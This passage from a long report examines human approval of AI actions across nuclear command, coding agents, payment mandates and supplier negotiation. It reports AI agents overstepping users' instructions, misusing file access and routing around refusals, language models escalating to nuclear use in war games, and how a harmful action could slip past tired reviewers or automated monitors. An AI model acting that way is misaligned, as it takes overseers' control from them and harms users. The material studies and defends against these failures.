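The remedy works less well when the first to act takes everything. A market-maker with ample capital still loses money on an outdated offer if rivals' orders arrive before it can withdraw the offer. Submarines similarly preserve a country's ability to retaliate but do not protect its cities. Reserves also do not stop a rival from committing first to a large demand, but they make the demand easier to refuse, since a buyer with a full warehouse loses less if there is no deal.

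Cost is the other obstacle. States pay for submarines because national survival may depend on them. A company's reserve stock ties up money, and a competitor that holds none can charge less until the next shortage. A company under enough price pressure may therefore give up the reserve that allowed it to wait for human sign-off, even if it never meant to give up the sign-off rule.

### What governments have promised

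On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had done so together. The statement is a political commitment without inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision itself, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect launches, interpret warnings and draw up options.

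The US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

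The ban was not yet law in early December 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, was still awaiting passage.

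The United Nations has had less success with the nuclear weapons states, whose support matters most. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

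The American vote came only a year after the Lima statement, but the two do not strictly contradict each other, because the resolution covers whole command systems and the statement covers one decision. The United States was also suspicious of international rules on AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

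Other countries cannot verify any of these promises. Satellites can show silos and submarines in port, but not whether a person or a program makes the launch decision. An inspector allowed inside a command bunker could watch an officer turn a key and still not know how the officer's instructions were produced or whether engineers had installed a way around him. Congress can question officials and withhold money, which gives the American rules some force at home but does little to reassure Beijing. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in early 2026, so the two countries no longer have an agreed limit even on weapons, which are far easier to verify than software.

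The rule that people make launch decisions has lasted without verification mainly because states have their own reasons to follow it. In the copper bargain, each company gained by dropping sign-off whatever its rival did. A nuclear state with submarines at sea gains little by automating its launch decision, and it would suffer from its own machine's mistake even if its rival kept a person in charge.

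This reasoning does more to protect the final decision than the information behind it. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command as calling AI "integral" to how the command interprets large streams of data. Kimball warns that faster analysis may leave people less room to oversee the key decisions and the plans that support them. Automation bias is a particular danger because a president with six minutes can hardly check an AI's assessment independently, and there may be no one like Petrov further down the chain who finds the warning odd.

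### Language models as crisis leaders

Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, to see how AI might behave if it made nuclear launch decisions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced what it intended to do, but was free to do something else. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the affected model knew this had happened.

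In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as raising its alert level. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts tended to speed up when both sides were highly credible. These results weaken the case that more believable threats keep the peace.

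Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser step that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described one of those steps as strictly limited to military targets. Human sign-off would not remove this danger, because a president can approve a limited strike that an accident then escalates.

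The numbers are small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Newer models have replaced all three. The models were also told they were leaders in a contest over territory, which may have led them to play to win. No people played the same games, although Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The games did not require a person to approve each move, so they cannot show how often that person would have stopped an attack.

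In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines governments handing more of their strategy to AI systems that mostly respond to each other. Leaders might then be afraid to take back control, because while they tried to understand the situation, their rivals' systems would carry on at machine speed. Mazarr tried out scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could end up in a spiral of moves and countermoves. He calls this evidence anecdotal, since he used only a few models and scenarios.

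He describes dozens of moves a day. Forty-eight would be one every half hour, which is far slower than trading on a stock exchange and leaves more time for each decision than a president would have during a missile attack. A government could staff a room around the clock to approve each move. The harder problem would come after a week or two, when the reviewers were tired and had approved several hundred moves whose combined effect none of them fully understood. A leader who then stopped the system would have to work out what its moves were meant to achieve while the rival's system kept acting. A pause that applied to both sides, like a trading halt, would remove that disadvantage, but the two governments would have to agree on it before the crisis began.

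## How people approve the actions of coding agents

Nobody knows how well officials would review hundreds of an AI agent's moves in a crisis, but software developers already do something similar. A coding agent writes programs by editing files and running commands on its user's computer, and it may ask permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Most requests are harmless, but approving a few of them would be disastrous. The companies that make these agents can see how people answer, so coding provides the best measurements of how repeated approval affects reviewers.

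### What the developer sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When it asks to run a command, the developer reads the command and allows or refuses it. As in the copper purchase, a person approves each act, but the developer is usually awake and at the keyboard.

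The text of a command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the command can also read the key that the developer uses to log in to other computers, with no sign of this in the approval request.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and judged that the way users gave approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. People are more likely to post about an agent when something goes badly wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

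### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) described an experiment that measured the failure rate directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved the request.

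Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that it would have allowed. This implies that both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have let 110 commands through, compared with 116 for the reviewer alone. The testers caught about one in twenty of the commands that the reviewer missed, which is lower than their overall rate, perhaps because those commands looked harmless to both.

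The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from 17 to 5 per cent, which is a direct measurement of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of their failure to stop these commands. If every tester had stayed as alert as testers were at the start, about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and breaks and shorter sessions cannot fix that. One cause may be automation bias, and another may be that testers had formed a habit of clicking through permission requests long before the study.

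The testers also had little at stake because the code was not theirs. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall over the session comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of that command at random. It also does not say how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer refused in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

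Anthropic has a commercial interest in the experiment's result. It sells the agent, which is worth more to customers if it can work for hours without them, and it published the experiment in its announcement that it was making auto mode the default. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) still found the argument about fatigue convincing, but noted that auto mode let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode protects users from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

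Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment, but the comparison depends on how often the systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, the 2.4 per cent would represent more harm per session than the 6.3 per cent. Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

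In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task, which is more revealing. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but they also describe the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, and users evidently do make that comparison.

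### The pressure to stop asking

According to Anthropic, before it changed the default, 62 per cent of users had at some point either used a mode that skips all permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

Users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* adds that the share passed 40 per cent by the 750th session, while interruptions rose from about 5 per cent of turns to 9 per cent. The newsletter interprets this as a deliberate change from approving actions beforehand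 to stepping in when something goes wrong. That method can work well for code, because programmers can restore earlier versions, but not for a contract that nobody can cancel.

Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). They chose to use it, so some may already have been more productive, and a count of proposed changes does not measure their quality. A manager comparing two teams would still notice a gap of that size. A software company that insists on approving each command is in much the same position as the manufacturer that was alone in keeping its sign-off rule, although it loses output rather than bargaining power.

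On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless someone had already fixed a different setting. A team could therefore stop approving individual actions without deciding to. Enterprise customers still had to choose auto mode, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the individual and team plans, extending it beyond coding.

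Auto mode makes the agent safer in the quarter of sessions that had no checks. But someone who used to read every command loses a check that may have been better than the automated one. Anthropic's evidence suggests that such people are rare, but they may be concentrated where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Reviewers who approve more as they go on

Reviewing a pull request is a slower kind of approval. The code is finished, the reviewer can take hours over it, and nothing changes in the main program until someone accepts the request. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

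The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal groups. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first group to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half the reviewers approved more in the second half of their reviews than in the first, but 28 per cent approved less.

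The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. In the same projects, the rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' later pull requests were probably no easier to check, because they were no smaller. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely at agents' code, or they may have learned that it was usually good.

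Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points also wrote about half a comment less per review. Reviewers whose rate barely moved wrote as many comments as before. But better code would have the same effect, since it gives reviewers more reason to approve and less to comment on. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

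Another of the study's results counts against the explanation that approval rose because agents improved. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with the calendar date after controlling for experience. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered more. However, a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is not much data for separating the two effects.

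Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Planting known errors, as Reid and colleagues suggested for detecting rubber-stamping, would help to settle this. Even then, a fall in the number caught would not prove that reviewers had become careless, because a sensible reviewer spends less time looking for bad code as it becomes rarer, and so misses more of what remains. Checking less is reasonable if somebody can repair the program later, but it is dangerous when the approval creates a contract.

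### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend not to notice or admit this. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

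Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. An agent that learns from its user's answers when to stop asking could therefore stop too soon.

In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they were more careful when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 per cent said they would never grant an agent full administrative control. These answers seem inconsistent with the behaviour of the testers who approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. This may be because the two groups were different people, or because someone can have a firm rule about dangerous requests and still fail to notice one.

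Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

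Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. These figures give companies little reason to rely on training courses about the dangers of AI. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

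Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without careful review. The survey can't show whether inspecting the changes made these developers more careful or whether they were more careful to begin with.

### Why asking less often can be safer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how extra requests can do harm. Let ℓ be the number of requests a person has received so far, and C the number they can handle before they begin to tire. The probability that they judge the next request correctly is

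r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is never wrong up to request C. Each later request lowers their reliability by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2. With C = 25, reliability is 0.5 at the 50th request and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and ten of them, scattered at random, are dangerous. If a person with a capacity of 25 reviews all 100, their average reliability is about 0.56, so they stop between five and six of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a filter approves the 50 safest-looking actions without human review, and one of them is dangerous. The person reviews the other 50 with an average reliability of 0.87 and stops about eight of the nine dangerous ones. In total, roughly two dangerous actions get through, down from more than four.

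The filter can cut too many requests. If it sends the reviewer only 25 actions, the reviewer makes no mistakes, but a filter that strict might let three dangerous actions run without review. If it sends 50, at least seven of the ten dangerous actions must be among them, or reviewing everything would be safer.

Turan ran a simulation, with a formula in place of a human reviewer, on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer's capacity was 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64 per cent of the actions, which let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Asking about all of them let 57 per cent through. When the capacity was 50, the safest share to ask about rose to 72 per cent. These results depend on Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire, which the simulation cannot test. The same assumption implies that someone could get a harmful action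 approved by hiding it among routine requests.

Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that reviewers get worse over time, but it contradicts the assumption that they start out perfect. Suppose a reviewer stops 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. Reviewing all 100 actions would stop about one of the ten dangerous ones, and reviewing only the 50 that the filter passes on would stop about one and a half. Asking less often still helps, but more than eight dangerous actions get through either way. A company with reviewers like these has to improve each review or find another reviewer.

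### Helping the reviewer or replacing them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for better reviews. They begin with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare case when they must intervene. Mitchell and colleagues believe that "oversight degrades the overseer" of coding agents in the same way.

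They also describe how the problem could make itself worse without anyone intending it. AI developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and train the agent to get more of it. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would teach the agent to write more such summaries, which would make the next reviewer less likely to check the work behind them.

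Their remedy is to design the work around the person overseeing it. For example, the reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it influences them less. The agent could finish a sensible unit of work before asking for review, instead of asking about each step. An employer could rotate reviewers, plant errors to test them, drop targets that reward speed, and bar people from reviewing work they stand to gain from. Several of these measures work even when the reviewer is not performing well.

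Mitchell and colleagues do not expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. They also do not expect better explanations to be enough, because a tired person will not read them closely and a fluent explanation can be wrong. They admit that users may dislike tools that slow them down, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

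Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions instead of the user. Actions that only read files, or that edit files within the project, skip review because they change nothing or are easy to reverse. For everything else, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever was blocked. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

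In tests of this earlier version, the automated reviewer wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent to it. For instance, it might have treated an instruction to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

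An automated reviewer does not get bored, and it removes most of the approval delay because it answers far sooner than a person could. This makes it attractive to any company with fast rivals. But it does not satisfy a rule that requires human sign-off, because no person approves the action. The reviewer interprets what the user has authorized in ordinary conversation and enforces that.

The experiment with 1,053 testers supports Mitchell and colleagues' diagnosis but does not necessarily support their remedy, because the testers had none of the help that the three propose. They saw isolated commands in code they did not own and had no time set aside for reviewing, so the experiment compared a well-designed machine with a poorly designed job for people. In a fairer comparison, reviewers would receive a few important requests, see the likely effects, and be tested with planted errors. Mitchell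 and colleagues draw on research from aviation, medicine and other fields to argue that these measures would work, but they did not test them on people overseeing agents.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on. This advice is hard to square with the figure of 13.6 per cent unless those reviewers are in a better position to judge than the testers were. Replacing human review everywhere else may put them in a worse position, because a developer who has not looked at a command for weeks will find it hard to judge the one that the automated reviewer returns after three refusals.

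Zhong and colleagues suggest a third approach, which is to let the agent work freely but delay the effects. Their file system holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area, and none reach the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews the changes once at the end instead of dozens of times along the way. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because rejecting changes later can't undo the agent's having read a password. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them.

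### From commands to deals

A purchasing agent could use the same approach while it compares suppliers and drafts terms. But the other company will not treat a draft as an acceptance, so the approval delay returns when a person or a system has to decide whether to accept the deal and make it binding.

Approving a deal usually requires knowing more about the user than approving a command does. Deleting a company's customer records is a mistake for almost any company, and a reviewer can recognise it without knowing much about the user. But whether to buy forty tonnes of copper at four per cent below the market price depends on what the manufacturer wants. It may be short of cash this month, or trying to move its business to another supplier. The automated reviewer's most common error was misjudging what the user had agreed to, so its 89 per cent success rate with dangerous commands probably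 overstates how well it would do with deals.

People seem better at judging what they want than at spotting danger in a command. They reject plans 13 times as often as commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, 51 per cent when it changed more than they had asked, and only 34 per cent over a risky command. This suggests having software check the supplier's identity and the arithmetic, while the manager considers whether the company wants the copper at all.

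Even in everyday tasks, people can find it hard to catch an agent that oversteps its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40 per cent of those seven. For a second group, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46 per cent of those seven.

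The automated reviewer had picked out every action that exceeded the user's request, but this made no apparent difference once a person had to decide. In the second group, 17 of 44 people let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that was outside the task. Cutting the number of approval requests from 18 to ten did not help either, although Turan's model would not predict a benefit if people can handle about 25 before they tire.

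Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A traveller who had not thought of a lounge pass might be glad of the suggestion, and nobody in the experiment was spending real money. An outsider often cannot tell whether someone approved a purchase through inattention or a change of mind. Employers testing their purchasing managers with planted errors would therefore have to use deals that are indisputably bad, such as one from a supplier the company has banned. They would learn little about whether the managers notice subtler deals that do not suit the company.

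A refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and took another route, and the person could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. If a manager refuses to let a purchasing agent buy forty tonnes of copper from one supplier, the agent might buy twenty tonnes from each of two others. That would be helpful if the manager disliked the supplier, but wrong if the manager did not want the copper. The manager needs a way to reject the purpose of a deal as well as the deal itself.

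In some respects, deals should be easier to oversee than commands. A manufacturer signs far fewer contracts than its programmers run commands, so its manager has less reason to tire, and the terms are usually easier to read than code. The people involved may also take deals more seriously, because a contract always affects someone outside the company who will rely on it. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when the agent reviews another team's work on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out.

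The manager still has to be awake to approve an action, unless they decide in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment could do this by setting a rule for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the agent to ask each time. Participants chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

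## How shopping and procurement agents get approval in advance

Approving each purchase individually doesn't work for someone who wants an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. According to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Meta reported in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200.

In an ordinary online purchase, the buyer approves the order by clicking a button. When software places the order, the shop cannot tell whether anyone wanted the goods, and it may have to refund the customer if they say they didn't. If the shop and the customer don't know each other, a mandate (the customer's advance approval) only works if both the shop and the bank can check it.

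### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure login standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 uses digitally signed documents to record what a user has authorised an agent to do, so any later change to those documents is detectable.

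AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of document. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the payment, including the amount and the recipient, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be closed or open. A buyer who signs a closed mandate authorises one finished order at a known price. A buyer who signs an open mandate gives approval in advance by setting limits on an order that does not exist yet.

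If the buyer is present, the agent first fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a description of the order, including the price, and so commits to fulfilling it. The agent drafts the checkout and payment mandates and sends them to a screen that everyone trusts, such as one in a banking app. The buyer reads the order and confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the app signs the closed mandates. The agent passes the payment mandate to whoever holds the buyer's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The holder checks the mandate and issues a code that can pay only for this order. The shop receives the code and the checkout mandate, confirms that the order has not changed, and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the code belongs to this order, and the shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

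AP2's *Flow Examples* also cover a buyer who will be away. The buyer uses the same trusted screen to sign open mandates. These contain the buyer's limits and a key that identifies the agent, so no other agent can use them. Later, the agent fills a basket, the shop signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates itself. It presents the open and closed mandates together. The wallet checks the payment against the buyer's limits, and the shop checks the goods.

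If the shop or the wallet cannot tell whether an order meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase. This protects the buyer from a doubtful order but brings back the approval delay, so the concert tickets may be gone by the time the buyer answers. The agent cannot avoid the checks by leaving out the mandates, because under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops can use to exchange orders, an order without mandates must fail once both sides have agreed to use them.

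AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions on a web page from misleading an agent, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker. The trusted screen and the checks must both run in ordinary code, without a language model.

### A pair of limited-edition shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes buying a limited-edition gold sneaker in women's size 9. The buyer authorises one pair, from one named shop, for at most $200, through open mandates that expire after an hour. In the sample data, the price is $199, and the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the mandates take effect and the order 6 seconds later. The table applies the same limits to other purchases.

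| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs in one order | Refused | The mandate covers one pair |
| One pair for $205 | Refused | The price is above $200 |
| One pair for $199, two hours later | Refused | The mandate has expired |
| One pair for $120 from another shop | Refused | The shop is not on the list |
| One pair for $199, with no right to return it | Allowed | No limit mentions returns |
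| One pair for $199, just before the price drops to $150 | Allowed | The price is below $200 |
| One pair for $199, after the buyer's sister has given her the same shoes | Allowed | Nobody has withdrawn the mandate |

The buyer can lose at most $200, even if someone tricks the agent. But the limits don't ensure that the agent chooses well, and they can block a purchase the buyer would have wanted, such as the pair for $120.

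The shop in the example offers returns for 30 days, but AP2 has no standard limit for returns, delivery dates or the condition of the goods. Anyone can define a new kind of limit, but a shop or wallet that does not recognise it must treat the order as failing. This is safer, but an unusual limit is useful only once shops and wallets have adopted it.

The copper manufacturer's manager wanted to authorise purchases of up to fifty tonnes a night at three per cent or more below the market price, which AP2's standard limits would not accommodate. The standard price limit is a fixed sum, so a discount from a moving market price would need a new kind of limit, and both sides would have to agree on a source for the market price. The standard limit on goods requires an exact quantity, so a mandate for fifty tonnes would not cover an offer of forty.

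Another weakness is that the shop, which profits from the sale, checks whether the order fits the buyer's limits on goods. A dishonest shop could accept an order that breaks those limits. The buyer would have the signed limits and the shop's signed order as evidence, but only after the purchase. The price ceiling is safer because payment companies check it too.

The signature may also be weaker evidence of the buyer's consent than it seems. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign for the buyer after getting the buyer's consent on the provider's own trusted screen, as in the sneaker example. The shop then relies on the provider's assurance that a person agreed. A signature made with a credential from an independent issuer, such as the buyer's bank, is better evidence because the shop does not have to trust the provider.

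To prevent double purchases, an agent must not offer an open mandate to a second shop until the first has rejected it. An agent trying to buy scarce tickets therefore cannot try several sellers at once with the same mandate, and a slow seller can delay it. The current version also doesn't cover passing mandates from one agent to another, which Reid and colleagues' controls on handovers were meant to make safe.

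Retailers and card companies are building similar controls. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced profiles for customers' shopping agents, a gateway for placing their orders, and new terms of use. Customers would be able to set spending limits, approve orders and revoke an agent's access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026). EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let banks and shops see what a consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely share today.

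### How Walmart's software negotiates with suppliers

Large companies let software negotiate with suppliers before any of these protocols existed. Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum since 2021, at first for small contracts that its own buyers had little time to negotiate.

Before Pactum's chatbot negotiates for a company, the company works with Pactum's staff to specify the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees it wants, which of these it would trade for others, and which limits the software must never cross, according to Kahn (2021) in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. It might, for example, pay a supplier sooner in return for a discount. The chatbot then negotiates with a person at the supplier. The buyer is no longer involved by that stage, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*.

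Pactum said its software had let Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save 3 per cent on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The contracts covered equipment that Walmart uses rather than goods it sells, and took days instead of weeks. About three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. A Walmart executive said in an interview cited by Gizmodo that the software had reached deals with 68 per cent of suppliers.

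MIT Sloan Management Review reports higher average savings, of 7 to 10 per cent, after Walmart extended the chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries. The two figures may cover different contracts. Both come from companies with an interest in showing that the software works, and neither account explains how the savings were measured.

Nobody at Walmart wanted to approve each deal because it would have taken too long. If 68 per cent of 2,000 negotiations succeed, a manager has 1,360 agreements to read. At ten minutes each, that is about 227 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, for contracts that Walmart had previously considered too small to negotiate.

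Speed mattered much less, because a small supplier to Walmart would probably wait a day for a signature, and no rival would take the deal in the meantime. Companies may therefore stop having people approve each deal even when nobody is racing them, because people's time costs more than the mistakes they would catch. A speed limit on all agents might protect human sign-off on a stock exchange, but it would not protect it in deals like these.

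Pactum's pricing also matters because its staff help set the limits. In 2021, it offered customers one plan that charged a fee for each successful negotiation and another that took a quarter of the first year's gains. The fee per deal gives Pactum a reason to prefer limits loose enough for suppliers to accept. The share of first-year gains gives it a reason to seek low prices even if the terms traded for them hurt the customer later, as when a long notice period keeps the customer tied to a bad supplier. A manager who approves a mandate should know who drafted it and what they stand to gain.

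Companies using similar software differ on whether a person must approve each deal. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that software negotiates freight prices at the shipping company Maersk, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart lets software agree replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone were all using AI negotiators at scale for binding supplier deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

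### When both sides use agents

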